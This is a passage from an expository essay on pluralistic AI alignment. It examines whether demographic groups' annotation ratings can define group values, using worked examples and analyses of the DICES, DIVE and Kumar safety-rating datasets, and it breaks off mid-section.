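# Can the ratings of a demographic group's members define the group's values? Preference annotation in pluralistic alignment

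## From one person's rating to a group's values

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in line with human values. Pluralistic alignment is the part of that project that tries to build systems that account for differences in people's values rather than follow a single average preference. Much of this work depends on annotators, who rate what an AI system has written or done. Researchers often sort the ratings by the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, religion or country, and treat the result for each demographic group as a record of what the group values. This interpretation depends on assumptions about ratings, preferences, values and groups, any of which can be false.

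Developers use ratings mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic process, as Coyne (2026) describes it in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several annotators have judged the same output, the developers combine their ratings. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score any output by that criterion, and adjust the language model to produce more high-scoring outputs. Newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

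In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a joke to tell at a Catholic priest's retirement party. Reply A is a mild joke about a priest who falls asleep while hearing confession. Reply B makes fun of the priest's golf instead. An annotator reads both and picks the better one.

To turn such picks into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual one, on which the probability of a choice $c$ grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

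$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here $\beta$ runs from zero, where people choose at random, to infinity, where they always choose the option with the highest utility. If $\beta$ is 1 and 60% of all ratings favour the confession joke (Reply A), then $U(A) - U(B) = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and training pushes the chatbot towards Reply A for everybody. The difference would be 0.41 whether everyone finds A slightly better, or six people in ten love it and the other four dislike it enough to leave the party.

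### Ratings kept apart by group

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, object that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise when it is signal. One remedy is to keep the ratings separate by group. Researchers then want to know the group response distribution, $P(y \mid x, g)$, which is the share of all members of group $g$ who would give answer $y$ to scenario $x$. If 60% of Catholics would pick the confession joke, $P(A \mid x, \text{Catholics}) = 0.6$. Most members will never see the scenario, so researchers can only estimate this share from the annotators they have.

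When groups do not overlap and between them cover the whole population, the pooled distribution is a weighted sum of the group distributions, with each weight $w_g$ equal to the group's share of the population:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\,P(y \mid x, g)$$

A model that fits a population well overall may not fit any group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show this with a constructed example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. In a similar case, suppose that Catholics and non-Catholics are equally numerous, and that 60% of Catholics and 90% of non-Catholics would pick Reply A, so that 75% of the whole pool would pick it. A model that predicts 90% for Catholics and 60% for non-Catholics also arrives at 75% overall, but it is wrong by 30 percentage points on each group.

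Sorensen and colleagues define three objectives for how a model should handle these differences. One is Overton pluralism, which a model has if its response contains every reasonable answer to a query. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. If asked whether the confession joke suits the party, a model like this would explain that many Catholics enjoy such jokes and that others think a sacrament shouldn't be joked about. Here, group ratings show whether an answer has enough support to be included, and above that threshold the exact share matters little.

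Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to faithfully reflect a stated attribute or perspective. For example, a user might ask for a joke that devout Catholics would accept. There may be one faithful answer when the attribute is a school of thought, but when it is a population, its members may still disagree. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can lead to stereotypes.

Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as the reference population would. For the priest's party, that means telling the confession joke in six conversations out of ten. This is the right way to simulate a survey but a rather odd way to help one user write a speech. Sorensen and colleagues also note that the randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

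None of these objectives specifies whose judgements count. Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate the model's objective from what they call the human reference, the people whose preferences define success. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Poles, Catholics and Polish Catholic women under 30 are three different references, even if the data for all three come from one survey. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 both specified an objective and tied it to an empirically grounded reference. The work on subgroups fell entirely under steerable and distributional pluralism, which judge the model against the group's own answers, so an error in interpreting those answers makes the standard itself wrong.

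### Four steps, each of which can fail

Suppose now that 200 Catholic annotators compare the two replies, that 120 of them pick the confession joke, and that the developer concludes that Catholics value good humour above reverence. The conclusion needs four steps:

1. A rating shows a preference.
2. A person's preferences show that person's values.
3. The annotators stand for the group.
4. The group has values, and its members' ratings reveal them.

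Even the step from rating to preference, which looks the safest, can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". An annotator who picks the confession joke may well have such a preference, but may also have clicked on the reply that came first, or have no opinion about clerical humour (survey researchers call the resulting answer a non-attitude). The candidate replies also limit what annotators can express. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people cannot select a viewpoint that never appears among the candidates, so an annotator who wants no joke about a priest at all has no way to record that.

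According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, annotators in RLHF are usually asked to compare outputs by how well they meet a criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than by which they prefer. The paper calls these goodness-of-a-kind judgements. An annotator can therefore honestly rate the confession joke as the more helpful reply and still think that a chatbot should not tell it.

### Do preferences capture values?

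A preference settles one case, whereas a value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many. Alignment research often conflates the two. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. They start from the distinction in moral philosophy between thin and thick concepts. "Preference" is a thin concept because it orders two options without showing why one is better. Values are mostly thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. People construct their preferences from these values, and the paper proposes modeling this process in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several distinct standards,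 weighs the standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. Someone comparing the priest jokes might consider how funny each one is, how kind it is to the old man, and whether it respects the sacrament.

A rating records only the end of this process. Two annotators might both choose the golf joke, one out of reverence for confession and the other because jokes about people falling asleep are tired. Their ratings would be identical, but they would disagree about a brilliant joke about confession, and a developer could not have predicted that from the first rating. The weighing can also fail, because some values may have no common scale. In that case the annotator neither prefers one reply nor is indifferent between them, but still has to pick one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people weigh their values differently in different contexts, so a reward model trained on one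 kind of judgement is unlikely to generalise beyond it.

Some evidence from actual ratings supports this. *PRISM* is a dataset that links people's profiles to their ratings of chatbot replies. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) took the *PRISM* conversations that concern values or controversy, estimated the values that each chosen and each rejected reply expressed, and measured the distance between them. Even in these conversations, annotators chose mostly on general quality, and they did not steadily cite values more often as the distance grew. This counts against inferring values from ordinary chatbot comparisons, where replies often differ in accuracy and style. It applies less to scenarios that researchers build so that the options differ in little except the value at stake.

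The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a preference is far from thin if one takes in everything that went into it. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the view that preferences in economics are total evaluations: they rank options in the light of everything that the person finds relevant. If so, values are already inside each preference, and enough preferences over enough different scenarios should let a researcher work out what they are. One pick between two priest jokes leaves reverence and boredom equally likely, but fifty picks that vary the sacrament, the target and the quality of the joke would tell them apart. (Hausman's account has its own critics. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference of this kind.)

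Some evidence suggests that values show through many judgements. *SOLAR* (2025) studied how Reddit users resolved conflicts between values in their comments, and found that values close in meaning tended to win or lose together, as one would expect if people apply lasting standards. But a written comment carries much more information than a click. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), which explains an annotator's ratings by a profile of the annotator's values, considers how to find annotators whose ratings even the best available profile predicts badly. These annotators may hold values that no profile describes, or they may be answering at random, and poor prediction alone is not enough to tell which. Wu and Bodhwani also caution that a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to any stable value.

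The reply succeeds in part. It shows that values can in principle be inferred from preferences, given many varied scenarios and a person whose standards stay the same. It is less convincing for a typical rating, because an annotator asked only which response is more helpful does not supply Hausman's total evaluation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard elicited preferences as information about what people care about, but object to treating them as the target itself. Researchers can also ask about values directly. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 959 participants in a nationally representative US sample completed a 57-item questionnaire, in which they said how similar a described person was to themselves. Their answers gave each participant a score on 19 values. A questionnaire has its own measurement problems, but its questions are about a person's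 standing standards, and the answers can be used to check what researchers infer from ratings.

### From the annotators to the group

Even a perfect account of 200 people's values describes only those 200 people. Catholics who do paid online tasks in English, for example, may differ from other Catholics in age, schooling and piety, and labelling their ratings "Catholic" cannot correct for that. In *Position*, an essay on disagreement between annotators, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) liken building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They recommend defining the target population, recruiting by quotas, and reweighting the sample afterwards where it is unbalanced, as survey researchers do. They also cite an analysis that found developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

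Sample size also matters. If the 200 annotators were a random sample, the observed 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at the 95% level. Splitting them by gender and into five age bands would leave about 20 people in each cell. If 60% of a cell gave the same answer, the margin would be about 21 points, so the true share could plausibly be anything from 39% to 81%. Comparing groups also requires that the question mean the same thing in each of them, a condition called measurement invariance.

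The last step, from the members' ratings to the group's values, is partly conceptual. A distribution describes how answers are spread over people. $P(A \mid x, g) = 0.6$ could describe a group in which 60% of members always accept jokes about confession and 40% never do. It could equally describe a group in which every member wavers and would pick the confession joke six times out of ten. Nobody in the second group has a firm view for a developer to respect. Wu and Bodhwani note that repeated observations can separate disagreement between people from change within one person, but a dataset with one rating per person per scenario has no repeated observations.

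Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible as tools for defining and auditing a reference population, and they warn against assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint. On that advice, the developer may report that about 60% of the sampled Catholics picked the confession joke. "Catholics value humour above reverence" is a different claim, and the 80 who picked the golf joke have some reason to object to it. Assuming that any one Catholic shares the majority's answer would be an ecological fallacy, an inference from a group's average to an individual. A group with institutions can also take a position as a body, as a conference of bishops does, but 200 separate ratings do not amount to such a position.

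### Extension, evidence and authority

How much of this matters depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. When ratings serve as extension, annotators apply the designers' own standard to cases the designers have no time to judge. When they serve as evidence, annotators inform the designers about ordinary facts or about what a community believes or prefers. When they serve as authority, annotators help decide how the system will behave, and their ratings count because of who they are.

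Coyne finds an example of each role in the literature. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their *InstructGPT* model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators by how well they agreed with the researchers' judgements. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd, which is closer to treating ratings as evidence. Jury learning, in which the developer chooses which groups determine a classifier's output and in what proportion, treats ratings as authority.

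The roles call for different procedures. In the table, Coyne's recommendations stand beside questions adapted to the priest's party.

| Role | Question for the annotator | Choosing annotators | Checking their work | Combining ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply best fits company policy on religious humour? | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' own answers, or agreement between annotators | One answer per scenario is usually enough |
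| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, may a priest repeat what he hears in confession? | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | One answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | Would most Catholics find Reply A offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers | The share giving each answer |
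| Authority | Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke? | A random and representative selection | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

A claim about what Catholics value can rest on evidence or on authority, and each needs different support. If it rests on evidence, a claim such as "most Catholics do not mind jokes about confession" is true or false whether or not the annotators have standing to speak for Catholics. It needs a sound sample and a question that people understand, and a better survey can overturn it. The annotators don't have to be Catholic, as long as they judge Catholic opinion well.

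If the ratings are treated as authoritative, the claim is that Catholics have a say in whether the chatbot tells such jokes. No survey result can establish that. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority merely by being an annotator, but suggests that a body of annotators might acquire some if they are selected by a random or representative process and the developer consents to be bound by their decisions. Coyne has the general population in mind. For a demographic group, one would also have to explain why its members should count for more than everyone else on this question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people a harm affects most directly might be favoured because they have moral priority or because they tend to know more about the harm. Of these reasons, only moral priority supports a claim to authority, since greater knowledge just makes the ratings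 better evidence.

A panel's ratings can have authority even when they are weak evidence of the group's values. Twenty Catholics who vote 12 to 8 for the confession joke tell a developer very little about Catholic opinion, but if the panel has the right standing, their vote can settle the matter, much as a jury settles a case. A flawless survey of 20,000 Catholics, however, gives them no say if the developer never committed to following it. Coyne recommends using judgements of offensiveness as evidence about the community and reserving authority for matters such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. He also describes an abuse in which a company advertises its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping much of the control, so that responsibility for harmful outputs seems to pass to people who never had the power to prevent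 them.

### What a low agreement score means

The table's advice against checking some ratings by agreement may seem strange, since agreement is a standard test of annotators' work. One of the usual measures is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings on the same scenario that differ. $D_e$ is the share that would differ if pairs were drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and it can fall below 0.

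Suppose two annotators judge ten jokes as offensive or harmless. They agree that four are offensive and four are harmless, and they disagree on the other two, so $D_o$ is 0.2. Of the 20 ratings, ten are "offensive" and ten are "harmless", so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability $2 \times 10 \times 10 / (20 \times 19) \approx 0.53$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.2/0.53 \approx 0.62$.

Now suppose ten Catholics judge the same ten jokes with great care. Six think it is acceptable to joke about clergy and call every joke harmless, while the other four think it is unacceptable and call every joke offensive. Each person is consistent, but 24 of the 45 possible pairs differ on every joke. $D_o$ is therefore about 0.53, $D_e$ is about 0.48, and alpha is −0.10. A manager who looked only at this score might dismiss all ten annotators. Alpha can also be low when annotators hardly disagree.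 If two annotators call nine of ten jokes harmless and differ on the last, alpha is exactly 0, because offensive ratings are so rare that chance alone would produce as much disagreement.

Carelessness lowers alpha, but so do real differences in values and vague questions. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may explain part of the low agreement in the literature, because some annotators try to guess the company's policy while others give their own view. Xu and colleagues report a study of two preference datasets, *MultiPref* and *HelpSteer2*, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were plain annotation error. When the ratings are supposed to be evidence about a community, a low alpha within the group may show that its members do not share a view of these scenarios. High agreement can also be misleading. The developer could raise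 the share of pairs that agree from 47% to 100% by dropping the four who objected to the jokes, without any Catholic changing their mind.

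## Chatbot safety ratings: does a demographic group share a view?

If the members of a demographic group share a view, they should agree with one another more than they agree with other people. Researchers have tested this mainly on safety ratings, in which annotators judge whether a chatbot's reply or a generated image is harmful. Members of some groups do agree more with one another, but usually only slightly more, and the many ratings come from relatively few people.

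### The DICES conversations

Much of the evidence comes from DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Its two samples were drawn from about 8,000 such conversations, none longer than five turns. For DICES-990, 173 annotators in India and the United States each rated some of the 990 conversations. For DICES-350, 123 annotators in the United States each rated all 350.

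Annotators in the smaller set answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could cause serious harm or incite hatred of a group. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. If no answer was "yes" but at least one was "unsure", the rating was unsure. Otherwise, it was safe.

The team aimed to recruit 120 people, ten in each of the 12 cells made by crossing three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). It recruited 123, but the cells were uneven, and 16 people were multiracial and fit none of them. The team removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

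Every DICES-350 annotator rated the same 350 conversations, so researchers can compare any two annotators directly, and differences between groups can't come from who saw which conversations. They can in most datasets, where each conversation gets three to five ratings from whoever is available. If Black annotators saw more conversations about race than White annotators did, the two groups' ratings would differ even if their members would have agreed on every conversation. The DICES-350 conversations are unusual, though, because the team sampled evenly from those that earlier annotators had called safe and unsafe. Agreement on ordinary chats could well be higher.

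### Two measures of agreement, two rankings

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured agreement within each ethnic group in DICES-350. The table gives two of their measures, Krippendorff's alpha and plurality size. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. Plurality size is the share of the group that gives the most popular answer, averaged over conversations.

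| Ethnic group | Annotators | Alpha | Plurality size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.716 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.705 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.661 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.675 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.744 |

White annotators rank first on plurality size but tie for last on alpha because plurality size is not adjusted for how common each answer is. If each member of a group called a random 80% of the conversations safe, about 80% of them would give the most popular answer each time, but alpha would be close to 0 because they would not agree on which conversations were unsafe. White men in DICES-350 chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool.

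The right ranking depends on what counts as sharing a view. General leniency towards chatbots is arguably a view, and plurality size reflects it. Alpha is the better measure of whether people object to the same things, although Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that it may overcorrect when one answer dominates. Plurality size also favours small groups. If nine people each tossed a coin, the more common result would average 64% of the tosses, but with 104 people it would average 54%.

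On either measure, no ethnic group comes close to consensus.

### Comparing a group with everyone else

High agreement within a group doesn't show that the group has a view of its own, because everybody else might agree just as much. GRASP (Group Associations in Perspectives) therefore compares two quantities. The first is within-group agreement, $C_I$, for which Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly use alpha. The second is cross-group agreement, $C_X$, which they calculate in much the same way, except that each pair consists of one member and one non-member. The group association index is their ratio:

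$$\text{GAI} = \frac{C_I}{C_X}$$

An index of 1 means members agree with each other about as much as with outsiders. Above 1, they agree more with each other. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests the real divisions in opinion don't follow the demographic label.

Suppose three Catholics and three non-Catholics judge four jokes as offensive or harmless. All the Catholics call only the first two jokes offensive, and all the non-Catholics call only the first one offensive. The Catholics never differ among themselves, so $C_I = 1$. Pairing each Catholic with each non-Catholic gives nine pairs per joke, or 36 in all. Only the nine pairs for the second joke differ, so the observed disagreement is 9/36 = 0.25. Because Catholics call exactly half the jokes offensive, a Catholic's rating and a non-Catholic's rating drawn at random would differ half the time, so the expected disagreement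 is 0.5. This gives $C_X = 1 - 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ and an index of $1/0.5 = 2$.

Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether such an index could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels. They keep each person's ratings together, randomly reassign the demographic profiles, recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real labels. Each shuffled group is as large as the real one, so the test also removes the advantage that small groups have on plurality size.

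There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six joke annotators are labeled "Catholic". Two of these choices, the true labels and the complete swap of the two groups, give an index of 2. The other 18 give 0.93 or 0.97. Randomly assigned labels would therefore produce a split this clean one time in ten. Adding a hundred jokes with the same pattern would not lower that probability, because there would still be only 20 ways to assign the labels.

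### Which groups stood apart

In DICES-350, grouping annotators by age or gender alone did not produce any index that differed significantly from chance. Among the ethnic groups, only Latine annotators had a significant index (1.14), and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Even at face value, the difference is small. Latine annotators had an alpha of 0.215 among themselves and a cross-group agreement of 0.189 with everyone else. If Latine annotators used "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" about as often as the whole pool, two of them would disagree on roughly 40% of conversations, compared with roughly 42% for a Latine and a non-Latine annotator.

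Larger differences appeared when Prabhakaran and colleagues crossed ethnicity with gender. White men had an index of 1.26, Latine women 1.20 and Black women 1.13. White women, at 0.75, and Asian women, at 0.54, agreed more with outsiders than with one another. White annotators as a whole showed no distinct view because the label combined a cohesive group of men with a divided group of women. However, only the result for White men survived the correction, and the pool contained just nine of them. With 20 groups tested, one or two would have crossed the uncorrected threshold by chance. Six did, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which.

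The team had planned its recruitment around groups defined by both age and ethnicity, but it did not report results for them because some were too small for a reasonable test. By the team's count, only two White millennials remained.

They also applied GRASP to D3, a much larger set of ratings in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were. With more than 500 people in each of eight world regions, differences were easier to detect. The index was significant after correction for annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), but not for those from the Indian cultural sphere or the Sinosphere. Yet agreement within regions was low, with a highest alpha of 0.143. A high index shows that a group is distinctive, but its members may still agree little with one another.

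### The same test on generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same index to DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for text-to-image models. The team chose its 1,000 prompt-image pairs partly because trained safety annotators had disagreed about them. The 637 annotators in DIVE fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. They rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

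The differences between whole groups were slight. When annotators rated harm to themselves, a randomly chosen rating from a woman had a 0.55 probability of being higher than one from a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black against White annotators, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for Gen Z against Gen X. All the gaps narrowed when annotators rated harm to others.

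Rastogi and colleagues argue that intersecting groups are more cohesive than broad ones, but this is true of only some of them. Black Gen Z annotators had an index of 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30, compared with 1.12 for Black annotators as a whole, and all three results remained significant after correction. However, East Asian and Latine annotators in Gen X both had an index of 0.83, and no combination of age and gender stood out.

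DIVE also provides a partial check on the results from DICES-350. In the table, one asterisk marks a result that is significant only before correction, and two mark a result that remains significant after correction.

| Group | Index in DICES-350 | Index in DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26** | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75* | 1.14* |
| Black women | 1.13* | 1.12* |
| Latine women | 1.20* | 1.03 |
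| Asian women | 0.54* | 1.05* (East Asian), 1.15* (South Asian) |

The one DICES-350 result that remained significant after correction did not recur, and two of the others changed direction. Only Black women had a similar index in both datasets. The earlier results weren't necessarily flukes, since images and chats may divide people differently. But a developer should not assume that a group with its own view in one task will have one in another.

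In another DIVE analysis, Rastogi and colleagues estimated how much the differences might matter in practice. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the images that the group would probably flag as unsafe when the others would not. For South Asian, Latine and Black annotators, the count was between 24 and 28 of the 450 pairs that concerned bias, or about 6%. A safety team might care a great deal about those pairs, but the simulation showed no reliable difference of this kind on the remaining ones.

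DIVE cannot show whether members of its 30 smallest groups share a view, because each group supplied only about one rating per pair. Each annotator saw about 50 of the 1,000 pairs, and the 31,980 ratings were spread across the 30 groups. Two Black Gen Z women, for example, seldom rated the same image.

### Apunim: measuring division inside a group

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, measure polarization rather than agreement. Annotators are polarized when they form two camps, and disagree only mildly when they spread out around one answer. The paper measures this with the normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU), which is calculated from a histogram of the ratings. If the ratings have a single peak, the bars only get shorter as you move outwards from the tallest one. nDFU is the largest rise along the way, divided by the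 height of the tallest bar. If ten people answer six "no", none "unsure" and four "yes", the bars fall from six to zero and then rise by four, so nDFU is $4/6 \approx 0.67$.

Their new measure, apunim (from "aposteriori unimodality"), compares a group's internal polarization with what one would expect if group membership made no difference. They first set aside conversations that hardly divide anyone. $P_{obs}(g)$ is the average nDFU of group $g$'s own ratings on the remaining conversations. $P_{apr}$ is the average nDFU when they split the same ratings at random into sets as large as the real groups. Then:

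$$\text{apunim}(g) = \frac{P_{obs}(g) - P_{apr}}{1 - P_{apr}}$$

If the random sets average 0.5, a group whose own ratings average 0.2 scores $(0.2 - 0.5)/0.5 = -0.6$, one that averages 0.5 scores 0, and one that averages 0.8 scores 0.6. A negative score means that members are less divided than a random set of annotators, as a shared view would produce. Zero means that the label makes no difference, and a positive score means that members are more divided than a random set.

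Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret the signs the other way round: they take a positive value to mean that the group is united against the rest and a negative one to mean that it is split. This conflicts with their own formula. An example in apunim's *Usage Examples*, which accompany the software, confirms the formula's direction. One group gives only low scores, another gives only high scores, and both come out strongly negative, at −1.35 and −1.78. (These values also fall outside the range of −1 to 1 that the paper states.)

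The table shows their statistically significant results, arranged by what the formula implies. Sap is a hate-speech dataset of 626 comments with five or six ratings each. Kumar is a toxicity dataset of 106,035 comments with five ratings each, from which they used a sample of 20,000. The table lists only some of Kumar's many groups.

| Dataset | Less divided than random sets | More divided than random sets |
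|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Black −0.04 | Asian 0.07 |
| DICES-990 | Latine −0.13, White −0.12, high school or less −0.08, Gen X or older −0.05, women −0.02 | Black 0.09, other ethnicity 0.08, Gen Z 0.06, men 0.03 |
| Sap | Black −0.30, women −0.18 | White 0.14, men 0.09 |
| Kumar | Religion not important −0.08, White −0.04, women −0.03, liberals −0.03 | Religion very important 0.05, conservatives 0.03, men 0.03 |

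For DICES-350, this arrangement fits the GRASP results, where Black annotators were slightly more cohesive than average and Asian annotators slightly less. It also reverses some of Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's conclusions. For instance, they write that very religious annotators agree among themselves, but by the formula these annotators are the more divided group.

Ethnicity does make some difference in all four datasets, but the direction varies. Black annotators are less divided than random sets in DICES-350 and Sap but more divided in DICES-990. For White annotators, the direction in Sap is the opposite of that in the datasets directly above and below it in the table. Women are the most consistent group and are less divided than random sets in three of the four datasets. Most of the values are close to zero.

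The significance tests are also somewhat suspect. For DICES-350, the paper lists 9,077 ratings by Black annotators, which is exactly the number 29 people would give by rating 313 conversations each. The DICES team started with 29 Black annotators and had 23 after removing unreliable ones, so the analysis evidently kept the people the team had rejected. More importantly, the function described in apunim's *Module Documentation* takes ratings, group labels and comment labels, but no annotator identifiers. Its random splits therefore cannot keep one person's ratings together the way GRASP's shuffles do. A person who finds nearly everything biased pushes the group's result in the same direction in many conversations, and the test treats each of those ratings as independent evidence, so a small group's peculiarities look more certain than they are.

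Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found that their measure needs about 20 ratings per item before its estimates stabilize. The Sap and Kumar datasets have five or six ratings per item, which leaves two or three from a group such as women.

### Ten people per cell

The DICES design called for about ten people in each combination of age and ethnicity. If 60% of a cell calls a reply unsafe, the standard error of that share is

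$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15 percentage points. The share among all young Latine Americans, say, could then plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 90%, and that assumes the ten are a random sample. Comparing two cells is harder still, since both shares are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 22 points, so two cells would have to differ by more than 40 points before one could be fairly confident that the groups differ at all.

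It is tempting to think that 350 conversations make up for this. Ten people who each rate 350 conversations produce 3,500 ratings, and 3,500 independent ratings would be plenty. But ratings by the same person are not independent, because some people are strict about everything and others are lenient about everything. Suppose $n$ annotators each rate the same $m$ conversations. The variance of the group's average rating is roughly

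$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in strictness between people and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance in one person's ratings from conversation to conversation. More conversations shrink only the second term.

If a group's members call a third of replies unsafe on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then ten annotators each rating 350 conversations would estimate the group's average with a standard error of about 6.4 points. Ten times as many conversations would reduce the error only to 6.3, whereas ten more annotators would reduce it to 4.5. Extra conversations do help researchers cover more topics and measure those ten annotators' own rates very precisely.

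### Who signs up

Recruiting more people reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for who agrees to take part. Rastogi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average. People who don't use Prolific, or who would never look at violent images for pay, are missing from all 30 cells. Having equal numbers in each cell makes the cells easier to compare, but the people in a cell may still differ from the rest of their group.

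The DICES annotators had a longer job, nearly 12 hours for 350 conversations at the median of two minutes each. A Black woman who finds racist abuse upsetting has good reason to turn the job down. If women like her would also rate more replies unsafe, the women who take it will make the group look more lenient than it is. The bias could also run the other way, if people who worry about online harm are more eager to volunteer. Neither dataset includes group members from outside the paid pool, so no one can tell from the ratings whether either bias exists.

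A larger sample can make a biased estimate more misleading, because the margin of error shrinks while the bias remains. If 60% of all Catholics would accept a joke about confession, but 75% of those who do paid online studies would, then a sample of 10,000 paid Catholic annotators would give an estimate of about 75%, with a margin of error of less than one point.

Aroyo and colleagues changed the pool again by screening out annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is sensible quality control, but it could also remove someone who sincerely believes that nothing a chatbot writes can be unsafe. Of the 19 people they removed, 14 were men and none were Latine, so the screening altered some groups much more than others before anyone measured how far their members agreed.

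## Predicting a person's ratings from their demographic group

The gaps between groups in DICES and DIVE were mostly small, but even a large gap can be of little use for predicting an individual's ratings. Suppose there are as many Catholics as non-Catholics, and 60% of Catholics and 40% of non-Catholics would pick the joke about confession. A developer who surveyed 1,000 people from each group would almost certainly find the difference. But a developer who knows that an annotator is Catholic will guess that person's pick correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

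Statisticians express this as the share of variance that membership explains. Count a pick of the confession joke as 1 and a pick of the golf joke as 0. Across everyone, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Each group's mean lies 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The share explained is therefore

$$\frac{0.01}{0.25} = 0.04$$

or 4%. The other 96% is disagreement among Catholics and among non-Catholics. Two random Catholics would make the same pick 52% of the time, and a Catholic and a non-Catholic 48% of the time. For membership to explain half the variance, the split would have to be about 85% against 15%.

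Inference works much better in the other direction, from a person's ratings to their group. Suppose there are 50 pairs of jokes, each with the same 60–40 gap, and that within each group a person's picks are independent of one another. An analyst who saw all 50 picks could correctly tell more than 90% of the time whether the person was Catholic, but would get only 60% of the picks right if they knew only the person's religion. A group can therefore have a distinctive pattern of ratings even though the group label hardly predicts any single rating.

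This is why the ecological fallacy is an error even when the group's average is accurate. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White annotators, who may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, although this need not be true of every White annotator. It is fine to use the group's 60% as a starting estimate for a stranger, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about that person.

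### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group labels help a model that already has each person's ratings. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators from the Kumar toxicity dataset, about 22 per person, and converted each one to "toxic" or "non-toxic". In their baseline model, a shared language model processes the comment, and a separate final layer for each annotator predicts that annotator's rating.

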